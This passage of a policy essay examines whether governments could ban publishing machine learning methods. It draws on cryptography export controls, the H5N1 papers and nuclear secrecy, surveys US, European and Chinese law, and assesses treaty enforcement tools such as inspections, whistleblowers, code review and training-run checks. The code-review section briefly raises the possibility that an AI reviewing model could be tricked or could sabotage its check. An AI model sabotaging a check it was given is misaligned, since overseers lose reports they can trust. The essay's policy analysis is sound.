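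By then the US government was already loosening its export controls on encryption. It moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to ordinary trade rules in 1996, and in January 2000 it lifted most remaining limits on retail products and public source code. American companies had complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

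The export limits delayed the use of strong encryption for years, even though the methods were public. To sell abroad, American companies often shipped software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one such key in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would have taken 3 × 10^26 times as long. Hobbyists ignored the law, but large companies obeyed it, so millions of people used the weaker software. A publication ban might similarly do more to stop companies from using new methods than to stop individuals from learning them.

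Secrecy lasted much longer in one case where few people knew the method. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers by comparing how pairs of similar messages are encrypted. The NSA already knew the technique, and IBM kept it secret at the agency's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it independently about sixteen years later, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The technique stayed secret more than twice as long as British intelligence had kept public-key cryptography secret. Both secrets began inside organisations that already had security rules, and neither method had been made public beforehand.

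### The H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads between humans. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The important result in each case was a list of mutations, about as short as a description of a machine learning method. Both teams had submitted their papers to leading journals before anyone decided whether the details were too dangerous to print.

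In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two bird flu papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no power to order this, but the journals held the papers while governments looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. Nobody could set one up in time. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, had described his results at a conference in Malta three months earlier, so some flu specialists already knew the outline.

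In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended full publication. In March, the US board examined revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it within days. His institution went to court because it thought a scientific paper should not need a licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the European export rules applied because his work had a practical aim and was not basic research. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside for procedural reasons, without deciding whether the rules applied.

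Redaction delayed the details by several months but did not suppress them. Measures aimed at the research itself had a larger effect. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. Relatively few laboratories did such work, and many depended on public money, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI research. A pause in public funding would therefore affect university researchers in machine learning much more than the leading companies.

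### Why nuclear secrecy lasted longer

One explanation for the difference between nuclear weapons and cryptography is that nuclear secrets had few substitutes and were recognisable to officials, and building a bomb required large facilities that other countries could see. If all three conditions are necessary, the nuclear example offers little support for a ban on machine learning methods. But the nuclear record does not fit these conditions perfectly either.

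Some stages of making a nuclear weapon can be done in several ways. A country can enrich uranium with centrifuges, by forcing gas through membranes, or with large electromagnets. In the 1980s Iraq secretly chose electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and largely declassified. Inspectors discovered the scale of the project only after the 1991 war, so its facilities were less visible than the explanation suggests. Officials also failed to recognize some secrets when they declassified the hydrogen bomb reports that ended up on a library shelf. Even so, most nuclear secrets were easier to identify than a machine learning method whose value appears only in large models.

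The table compares how well each condition holds in the four fields.

| Field | Few substitutes | Recognisable secrets | Visible production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | At some stages | Usually | Usually |
| Cryptography | No | Usually | No, an ordinary computer is enough |
| Modified H5N1 | Partly | Yes | No, a small specialised laboratory is enough |
| Machine learning | Rarely | Often not | Only for large training runs |

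Machine learning methods often have substitutes. For example, a different optimizer might save nearly as much compute as a suppressed one. The transformer may be an exception, since older architectures performed far worse at scale, but researchers have since built competitive models that replace much of its attention with other mechanisms.

Machine learning comes closest to meeting the condition about facilities. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a government that controls the chips can tolerate some leaks, much as the Nth Country design was harmless without plutonium. But even the best bomb design needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for machine learning. Controls on nuclear materials could keep working after the designs became known, whereas leaked machine learning methods weaken limits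 on hardware. Controlling machine learning would therefore depend more on secrecy than controlling nuclear weapons did, even though the conditions for secrecy are worse.

### Stopping a publication in advance under US law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are most suspicious of laws that stop speech before anyone has heard it, which is called prior restraint. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that a government could use prior restraint in exceptional cases, such as to prevent publication of the sailing dates of troop ships during a war. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

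A paper on cheaper training would rarely meet that standard, because harm would come only if someone else used the method, had enough chips, combined it with other advances and lost control of the result, perhaps years later. Judge Warren did stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article, but he relied on the well-known effects of the hydrogen bomb, which the article concerned, and on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had specifically authorised injunctions. Congress could pass a similar statute for machine learning, but it couldn't supply evidence that a particular optimizer was as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb.

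A requirement to submit every paper for approval would also have to meet the standard the Supreme Court set in a 1965 case about film censorship. The Court held that a licensing system must decide quickly, give applicants prompt access to a court and make the censor prove that a work is unprotected. A regulator with tens of thousands of papers to review each month could easily be too slow to meet that standard.

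Punishing authors after publication avoids the rule against prior restraint, but a law that forbids papers because of their subject still has to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing human extinction would count as a compelling interest if a court accepted that the risk was real. The government would find it harder to show that the law was narrow, especially if it covered every 1% gain in efficiency. The closest precedent that helps the government is from 2010, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but stressed that people could still speak independently of those groups. Teaching a method to a known secret project is much closer to the banned conduct than posting a paper for everyone is.

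The government has more freedom to restrict publication by people who have agreed to conditions. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former intelligence officer's promise to submit his writing for review. The government could require similar promises from its employees and contractors, and could classify research that it controls. Neither measure would apply to a hobbyist on Reddit who had never signed an agreement.

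### Whether code counts as speech

A method can appear as an equation, an explanation in English or a program. American law clearly treats an ordinary scientific explanation as speech, but judges have disagreed about programs because a program also makes a machine do something. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals panel in Philadelphia and reviewed three older rulings that people often cite for the idea that all code is speech.

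Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student and challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal district court ruled in his favour in 1996, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that cryptographers used source code (the version of a program that people can read) to express ideas. The dissenting judge compared the code to a tool. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government had relaxed its rules. The case is therefore a much weaker precedent than its reputation suggests.

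In Junger (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court did not strike down the encryption rules but sent the case back to a lower court to judge them under intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law can restrict some speech if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

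Corley (2001) concerned DeCSS, the DVD program that people had copied onto T-shirts and into poems. The appeals court accepted that code is speech because programmers use it to communicate with each other, even when it is written for machines. But the court upheld the restriction because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, not the ideas it conveyed.

That reasoning would help defend a ban on ready-to-run training programs. It would help much less with a ban on papers, because that ban would be meant to stop people from learning how a method works. Congress would have the best chance in court with a law that prohibited working code but allowed equations and explanations. But anyone could then publish the attention formula, and a competent programmer or an AI assistant could write the code from it, so the law would do little to stop short methods from spreading.

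The 2026 ruling made code somewhat harder to defend as speech. Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. The company argued that the First Amendment protects all code, but Krause and her two colleagues held that it does not cover code with no expressive purpose or use. They compared the company's argument to claiming a right to rob banks because a robbery would teach others how to do it.

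Under the panel's test, a judge considers the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, and its purpose. The panel did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company had not supplied enough facts about them. It also discussed an older distinction between a book about mushrooms, which counts as expression, and an aeronautical chart, which is more like a compass. A paper explaining Muon would be like the book. Low-level code for running one training step on a particular chip might be closer to the chart, though researchers also learn from reading such code.

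Lawyers have read the ruling in different ways. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presents it as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the panel agreed that some code is speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal commentary, treats it as a new obstacle for people who want that protection. The two readings are compatible, because a company that publishes code for other researchers can now cite another appeals court in its favour but has to prove how people use the code.

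The decision may not be final. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered automatically or only if there is further evidence that it is expressive. New Jersey first declined to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

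The panel's ruling on vagueness matters more for the wording of a ban. The company claimed that the New Jersey law was too vague, and the panel disagreed because a file either can or can't program a printer to make a gun. A jury may find that hard to establish in a particular case, but it knows what fact it has to find. A law against methods that "dramatically" reduce compute would give a jury no such fact to find. A numerical threshold would largely solve this, but the law would also have to specify the model size at which to measure the saving.

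The New Jersey case is also a small example of what such laws achieve. The law changed whom one company would supply, but the files stayed available in the rest of the country. The company removed its files in July 2018 after a warning from the state's attorney general, and for several months sent them to customers by post on memory cards. It put them back online in 2020 and now screens out everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

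Researchers might have to wait until they face a credible threat of prosecution before they can challenge a publication ban. HODLFM, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a federal judge in Texas dismissed a case by Michael Lewellen, a developer who feared he could be prosecuted for publishing his software. The judge found no credible threat of prosecution, partly because the Justice Department had changed its policy. An author could show such a threat more easily if prosecutors openly enforced a ban on machine learning papers. A rarely used ban might discourage people from publishing for years before a court ruled on it.

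### Patents and export controls

Two American laws already let officials restrict technical information. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. Roughly 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years, many of them on inventions the government paid for. Each order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. But the orders apply only to people who seek a patent, and a machine learning researcher can post a method without applying for one.

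Export controls cover more people, because telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. But the main trade rules exempt information that an author has published or intends to publish as fundamental research. A method that would need a licence if a company sent it privately to a foreign customer can become exempt when the company posts it for everyone. Officials could remove this exemption by changing the regulations, but that would revive the dispute in Bernstein over requiring a licence to publish.

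The government has tended to keep that exemption for AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of some advanced models' weights, but it exempted weights that anyone could already download. Four months later it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Whether weights are speech is unclear, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they are. A paper explaining a method has a much stronger claim to protection than weights do.

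Officials can act quickly when a company still controls what they want to restrict, but no company has that kind of control over a published method. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide.

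### The European Union, Germany and China

European law lets governments restrict speech more readily than American law does, as long as the restriction is proportionate. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and scientific research, but permits limits that are defined in law and necessary for an important public purpose. A court would probably accept preventing a catastrophe as such a purpose, then ask whether a less severe rule would have been enough. The EU's export regulation exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain, though the Dutch flu case shows that judges may interpret the research exemption narrowly. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it offers no ready basis for a publication ban.

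Germany would have particular trouble introducing compulsory review before publication. Its constitution, the Basic Law, states that "there shall be no censorship", and the Federal Constitutional Court takes this to prohibit any system in which authors must submit work to an authority before publishing it. A good purpose doesn't justify an exception. Research and teaching have separate protection, which the state can limit only to defend other constitutional values, such as human life. Courts might therefore still uphold a narrow law that punished people after publication. Parliament could amend the censorship clause with two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

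China's constitution also mentions freedom of speech and scientific research, but courts there do not use it to strike down laws. Its state secrets law covers science and technology, and the government keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. Since 2021 China has also restricted the publication of software flaws. Companies must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is available. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had reported a serious flaw to the American foundation that maintained the software, and the company had not promptly told the ministry. A publication ban would therefore fit existing Chinese practice fairly easily, although in the Alibaba case the state learned of the flaw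 only after the information had gone abroad.

### What a treaty could change

A treaty could require the United States to pass a publication ban, but it couldn't make an unconstitutional ban lawful. In a 1957 case about military trials of American civilians abroad, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot use an international agreement to escape the Bill of Rights. Germany has a similar limit because treaties normally rank as ordinary federal law, below the constitution. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that even measures carrying out a United Nations Security Council decision must respect fundamental rights.

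A treaty could still strengthen the case for a ban in court. If the United States acted alone, an author could argue that censoring her paper was pointless because a foreign laboratory would publish the same idea. That argument would be weaker if nearly every country had agreed to the same rule. A treaty could also allow Congress to pass laws it might otherwise lack the power to pass, but this matters little here because Congress can usually regulate research and publishing as part of interstate and foreign commerce.

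The larger benefit would be outside the courtroom, since American encryption controls lost much of their value when foreign companies sold the same products. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. These estimates are for AI development as a whole, not the publication of methods, but they may explain why MIRI's draft depends on nearly every other country joining.

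In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and related technology, agreed to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. But the arrangement isn't legally binding, and its general rules exempted software in the public domain, so most members could restrict what a company sold while allowing a programmer to give the same code away. A treaty against publishing machine learning methods would have to remove that exemption.

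## What enforcement would require

To enforce a ban on publishing machine learning methods, a government has to find the people who break it. Satellites that can spot a missile base can't detect an engineer explaining an optimizer to a friend. Proposals for enforcement therefore rely on indirect tools, such as questioning researchers, rewarding informers, reading code and inspecting the chips that a new method would run on.

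### Agencies, interviews and inspections

MIRI's draft treaties put most of their rules for policing research into one article. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the forbidden areas and explains the limits to them. The agency would also punish violations and run a secure system for reporting forbidden methods that people discover by accident.

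Countries wouldn't trust each other's agencies, so an international body would check compliance. Its inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in a neighbouring field. They could also track where those people worked, and station auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. The website version of Scher and colleagues' proposal also let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts. Their later draft leaves that out and adds that a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.

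Neither draft sets a penalty. Scher and his co-authors cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act, and suggest in a footnote that countries might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also mention paying people to stay out of forbidden work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in civilian jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar scheme for AI would be affordable, since paying the roughly 5,000 technical staff of leading companies $500,000 each per year would cost $2.5 billion annually. But such payments would do little to stop someone who wanted to publish out of conviction.

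Reports of accidental discoveries would go to the treaty's Research Controls division, but another article requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A researcher who reported a dangerous method would therefore give it to the two governments best able to use it in secret. The drafters could limit who sees the technical details, but then both governments would have to trust the body's account of what it had received.

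A country that suspected another of hiding a project could request a surprise visit, called a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. They might find a chip, but not a formula that someone had memorised. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year. If a secret laboratory occupied one of 1,000 plausible buildings, 20 random inspections would have a 2% chance of finding it, so inspectors would depend on good tips.

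The voting rule is a bigger obstacle. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto one on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one country requests of another goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, though no country has ever requested one. The United States and China would probably rely on their own intelligence services to watch each other, and the draft forbids members to interfere with that kind of monitoring.

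### Three kinds of violator

Scher lists many more tools in his 2026 paper on verification, but first describes the people those tools would have to catch. A secret state project would have excellent security and perhaps hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know that it existed. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be highly skilled at building AI, but it would generally obey the law and could agree to inspections. Rogue academics and other people with few resources might continue their research out of conviction. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come from an entirely new approach to AI.

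His 28 mechanisms fall into four groups.

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, pre-publication review |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods, monitoring what AI models are asked to do |
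| Keeping knowledge and models from spreading | 3 | Securing the methods and data that companies already have |

Scher ranked the mechanisms in each group informally, weighing costs against benefits. Pre-publication review comes eighth among the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations, behind code review, auditors and monitoring software on employees' computers. That order makes sense because a manuscript appears only after somebody has done the forbidden research.

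### Reviewing papers and code

Under Scher's version of pre-publication review, high-risk organisations and researchers would send their results to the authorities before releasing them. This would involve far fewer papers than screening all of arXiv. If each of the 5,000 staff at leading companies wrote two papers a year, reviewers would receive 10,000 a year, less than a quarter of what arXiv received in October 2026 alone. Researchers doing high-risk work would also have to stop developing code in public repositories, because this could make a method public before anyone reviewed it.

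This kind of review would mainly prevent accidental violations. A company that wanted to obey the law would learn that its paper was prohibited and withhold it. Someone who had decided to break the law wouldn't submit the paper, and a hobbyist probably wouldn't be required to.

Automated code review would catch some forbidden work earlier. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and alert inspectors only when it found a likely violation, so they wouldn't see the company's other secrets. If 5,000 engineers each made four code changes a day, the system would review 20,000 changes daily. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to examine 200 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, they would examine 20, which a small team could manage.

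Scher points out that inspectors would need proof that the system had reviewed all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it. The reviewing model might lack the necessary skill or try to sabotage the check. It would also need a clear rule, because a program can often detect that a training algorithm is unfamiliar but can't determine whether an improvement is "dramatic" any better than a human examiner can.

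Neither kind of review covers people outside the declared organisations. If groups defied the ban openly, investigators could find them by monitoring their papers, as Scher suggests, and the events they organise. But an author who published once under a false name might leave too little evidence to identify her.

### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers as the most promising way to find secret projects. His model for rewarding them is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. It doesn't require rewards, and the drafters warn that governments may see them as payment for betraying one's country.

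The American programme can afford large rewards because it fines rich companies. Hobbyists couldn't pay such fines and secret state projects would refuse to, so governments would have to fund many of the rewards themselves.

Whistleblowing works best against large groups. If each member of a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 500 people would have a 99% chance of being exposed that year, and a project of ten would have a 10% chance. Someone working alone has no colleagues to report her, though a friend or relative might.

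That 1% is only an illustration, and the real rate in a state project could be far lower. The Soviet Union ran an illegal biological weapons programme from the early 1970s through Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected violations, but they had no detailed account from inside until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat's staff faced severe punishment for talking and had little access to foreigners. Asylum and rewards would make disclosure more likely, but a government determined to hide a project could isolate its staff in the same way.

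### Stopping the use of a method instead of its spread

Scher's most useful proposal for dealing with leaked methods is a check on training runs. Owners of monitored chips would submit their training code, and inspectors would confirm that every relevant method in it was either already known when the treaty began or unimportant for frontier AI. If a blogger published an optimizer that halved the cost of training, thousands of people might read about it, but no company could use it on a large monitored cluster without an inspector finding it in the code.

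To stop a method from being used at scale, a regulator would need to control the owners of large clusters, who are fewer and easier to find than the people who know the method. Stopping the method from spreading would require control over all of those people. Controlling clusters works best against methods that depend on scale, which a secret project with a few dozen chips might discover but couldn't fully exploit.

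A company could submit harmless code and run something else. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could test for this by repeating part of the declared work on other computers and checking that the results match. Both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak commercial or military secrets, which the researchers say would be difficult to achieve.

The check fails when the inspectors don't know about the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in their draft treaty. The table extends that estimate to larger clusters and adds the drafters' judgement of how hard each would be to find.

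| H100s | Difficulty of finding the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The treaty allows it without monitoring | 2 years |
| 100 | Probably hard | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |

The most worrying clusters have between about 100 and a few thousand chips. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s running for a year could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly eight times what it took to train DeepSeek's R1. In his 2025 talk on the treaty, Scher compared the power use of one H100 to that of an average home, so this cluster would use about as much electricity as 1,000 homes. A government could easily hide that power use inside a military base or a factory. If the project also had a leaked method that halved the computation needed for training, its 1,000 chips would do the work of 2,000.

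Owners of small clusters could also pool their chips. Sixty-three owners with 16 H100s each would have just over 1,000 between them, without anyone breaking the limit on chips. Training one model across all of them over the internet is slow with ordinary methods, and the treaty would prohibit research into better ones. The hardware limit therefore depends partly on keeping methods for training over the internet from improving.

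Some methods can improve an existing model's performance without a training run, such as better prompts or software that lets the model plan and check its own work. Scher proposes running automated classifiers on people's requests to AI models and on the models' outputs. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so he thinks the classifiers would give high confidence only if nearly every relevant cluster were monitored.

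### What strong secrecy costs a company

RAND's report on protecting methods gives a sense of how disruptive serious secrecy is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. A company at any level would also apply the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
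| 1 | An amateur with $1,000 and a few days | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | A professional with $10,000 and a few weeks | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Monitoring employees' behaviour, banning personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state-backed group of 100 with $10 million | Reviewing publications and social media use, strict travel rules, shielded rooms |
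| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion | Government-standard vetting, isolated buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A disloyal employee is the most likely source of a leak under a ban, and security level 3 is the lowest level meant to stop one. RAND's researchers think companies could reach it without changing drastically, though employees would notice the restrictions. At level 4, staff would have to report certain relationships and submit to searches when leaving secure rooms. At level 5, they could discuss the method only in approved places, and nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects. Building the facilities and vetting the staff could take years and might require government help.

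Even for level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that it could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They think isolating methods completely is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, because people have to know the methods to use them. The experts they consulted agreed that human sources are a primary risk but disagreed about whether the strictest protections are worth the lost productivity.

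A research ban would reduce some of this burden, because governments would have fewer new secrets to guard if no lawful laboratory were inventing better training methods. They would still need strong security for the unpublished methods that companies already have. They would also need it for the regulators who read reports of forbidden discoveries, because the regulators' archives would be an obvious target for spies.

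### Extending secrecy to universities and hobbyists

Many academics would resist measures like these, and universities are much more open than companies. Students and visitors come and go, researchers present unfinished work at seminars, and a doctoral student normally has to publish a thesis. At level 4, someone would have to approve that thesis, as well as the student's social media posts and trips abroad.

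Background checks on AI researchers would be harder to coordinate between governments than to pay for. The US government charges its own agencies more than $5,000 for a top-secret background check. Checking all 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences at that price would cost about $350 million, less than many companies spend on a single data centre. But many of those people live outside the United States or are not citizens of the country where they work, so several governments would have to investigate them and accept each other's results.

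Universities could separate sensitive work from the rest, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does by conducting classified research at a laboratory away from its main campus. That works when officials can tell in advance which projects are sensitive. But projects the treaty encourages, such as those on medical images or climate models, can also produce machine learning methods, so separating only the obviously sensitive projects would miss many researchers who might invent such methods.

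A hobbyist has no employer who could install monitoring software or check her bag at the door. To watch her as closely as a level 4 company watches its staff, the police would have to read her private messages and search her home computer. Doing that to the millions of people with basic machine learning skills would require mass surveillance, and many of them use encrypted messages that police can't easily read. It would be more realistic for governments to accept that hobbyists will share some methods, and to limit the chips needed to use them.

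### Three possible regimes

Regimes built from these tools could vary widely in strictness. A light regime would punish people who publish forbidden methods and require websites to take the methods down. A medium regime would add pre-publication review, automated code review, and interviews with researchers at declared organisations. A strict regime would add international inspections, limits on unmonitored chips, and checks on every large training run.

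The table gives a judgement of what each regime could plausibly achieve against Scher's three kinds of violator.

| Regime | Known companies | Academics and hobbyists | Secret state projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Large slowdown | Some slowdown, little delay | Slight slowdown, because there are fewer papers to read |
| Medium | Large slowdown, and delay for methods found inside | Large slowdown at universities, little effect on hobbyists | Slight slowdown, with some chance of exposure |
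| Strict | Large slowdown, and little use of new methods at scale | Large slowdown, and little use of new methods at scale | Substantial slowdown if the project needs a large cluster, otherwise little |

Under the light regime, a company would probably close an engineer's project before she found, for example, an optimizer that halves the cost of training. Such closures account for most of the slowdown. If she found the optimizer anyway and posted it anonymously, websites would delete some copies, but only after thousands of people had saved others.

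Under the medium regime, a company's code review system might flag a researcher's optimizer before she had told anyone outside the company. If only a few colleagues knew about it, it could stay secret for years, as IBM's code-breaking technique did. A hobbyist who found the same optimizer at home would not have to put the code through such a review.

Even the strict regime would not keep a posted optimizer secret, but it would stop nearly everyone from using it to train a large model. The exceptions would be projects with hidden clusters, most of them probably run by governments. None of the regimes could reliably suppress every method, although the medium and strict ones might suppress a method that few people knew.

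Governments could set up the light regime fairly quickly, though it would face constitutional challenges in countries such as the United States. The strict one would take much longer. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research and development. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are ready now, and inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do without the missing technology. One device they favour, a tamper-resistant processor attached to an existing chip, could take less than two years to design and test.

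### Countries that refuse to join

A country outside the treaty could let people publish anything. Researchers in member countries could read its websites, and blocking those sites would not stop determined readers. The publication ban would then depend on each member punishing its own citizens for copying or using what they read.

The MIRI draft does more to restrict what non-members can build than what they can publish. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them, which would also give countries a reason to join. If a country tried to develop superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Under the draft, other members should not retaliate against a country that takes such action within the rules.

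Destroying a data centre would not make people forget a method. The draft allows these actions only when they are necessary and proportionate to stop the development of superintelligence, so an airstrike on a country that merely hosted forbidden papers would be hard to justify. Sanctions would be a more plausible response, but their record is mixed. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has not disarmed despite United Nations sanctions. Its nuclear programme also depended on large facilities, whereas publishing methods online requires only a server.

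A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its AI chips before it left. Its researchers and officials would still know everything they had learned, including anything the officials had seen while working for the treaty's technical body. If the country later obtained chips, it could start with better methods than a country that had never joined.

Researchers might also move to a country outside the treaty. In his 2025 talk, Scher suggested borrowing the measures that governments use to stop intelligence officers and soldiers from defecting. Restricting AI researchers' travel would be a much more serious step because, unlike officers and soldiers, they did not accept restrictions when they took their jobs.

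### Objections to the machinery

Critics object that this enforcement would give governments dangerous powers. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". It argues that banning research on a useful general technology, and enforcing the ban with international military power, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. The reviewer also rejects the book's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, so he thinks the plan would do this harm for almost no benefit.

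Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips and records of researchers. They reply that continuing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because even if it could be controlled, only one to ten people might control it. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight. The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only readers who think somebody may build it soon. It also doesn't show that each surveillance measure is necessary, since a government could limit chips without tracking where every researcher works.

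A government could also misuse the ban politically by accusing an inconvenient scientist of forbidden research, and the vague definition would make the charge hard to disprove. Officials would have a reason to hold the trial in secret, because the evidence might contain a forbidden method. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks, and he thinks the danger depends on the enforcement mechanism. A whistleblower hotline intrudes on few people, while monitoring software on a researcher's computer could reveal nearly everything she does.

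Enforcement would also harm innocent people by mistake. Scher lists lie detectors as an extra screening mechanism, while noting that scientists have not established their reliability. In 2003, the US National Research Council illustrated the problem of false positives with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that included ten spies. A polygraph test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. Scher argues that even a weak signal could justify further investigation, but in this example 199 out of every 200 people investigated would be innocent.

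In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They say that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that governments would need ever harsher measures to keep control as training becomes cheaper. They add that relying on a few approved models would create new dangers, because a flaw in one would affect everyone who used it. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

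Their argument is mainly about models, but it applies more strongly to methods, which are much easier to copy. It is weaker against a research ban, because it assumes that training will keep getting cheaper, a trend the ban is meant to slow. Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience would be enough, because some attacks may be much cheaper than any defence, and defenders may need time to catch up even where defence eventually wins.

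The plan also needs the consent of nearly every country with the skill and chips to build advanced AI, especially the United States and China. Because the political will is missing, Scher and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials and exchanges of information about data centres. Those steps could build trust, but they would not restrict research, so the ban would have to wait until the two governments were willing to accept such limits.

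Scher himself is unsure that the enforcement measures would work. In his 2025 talk, he called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of tools as "a kitchen sink approach". His 2026 paper is far more detailed, but he still sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects them to become more dangerous if AI systems learn to do most AI research before a treaty begins. A hidden project would then need chips but few or no human researchers, so inspectors would have hardly anyone to interview and there would be few insiders who might report it.
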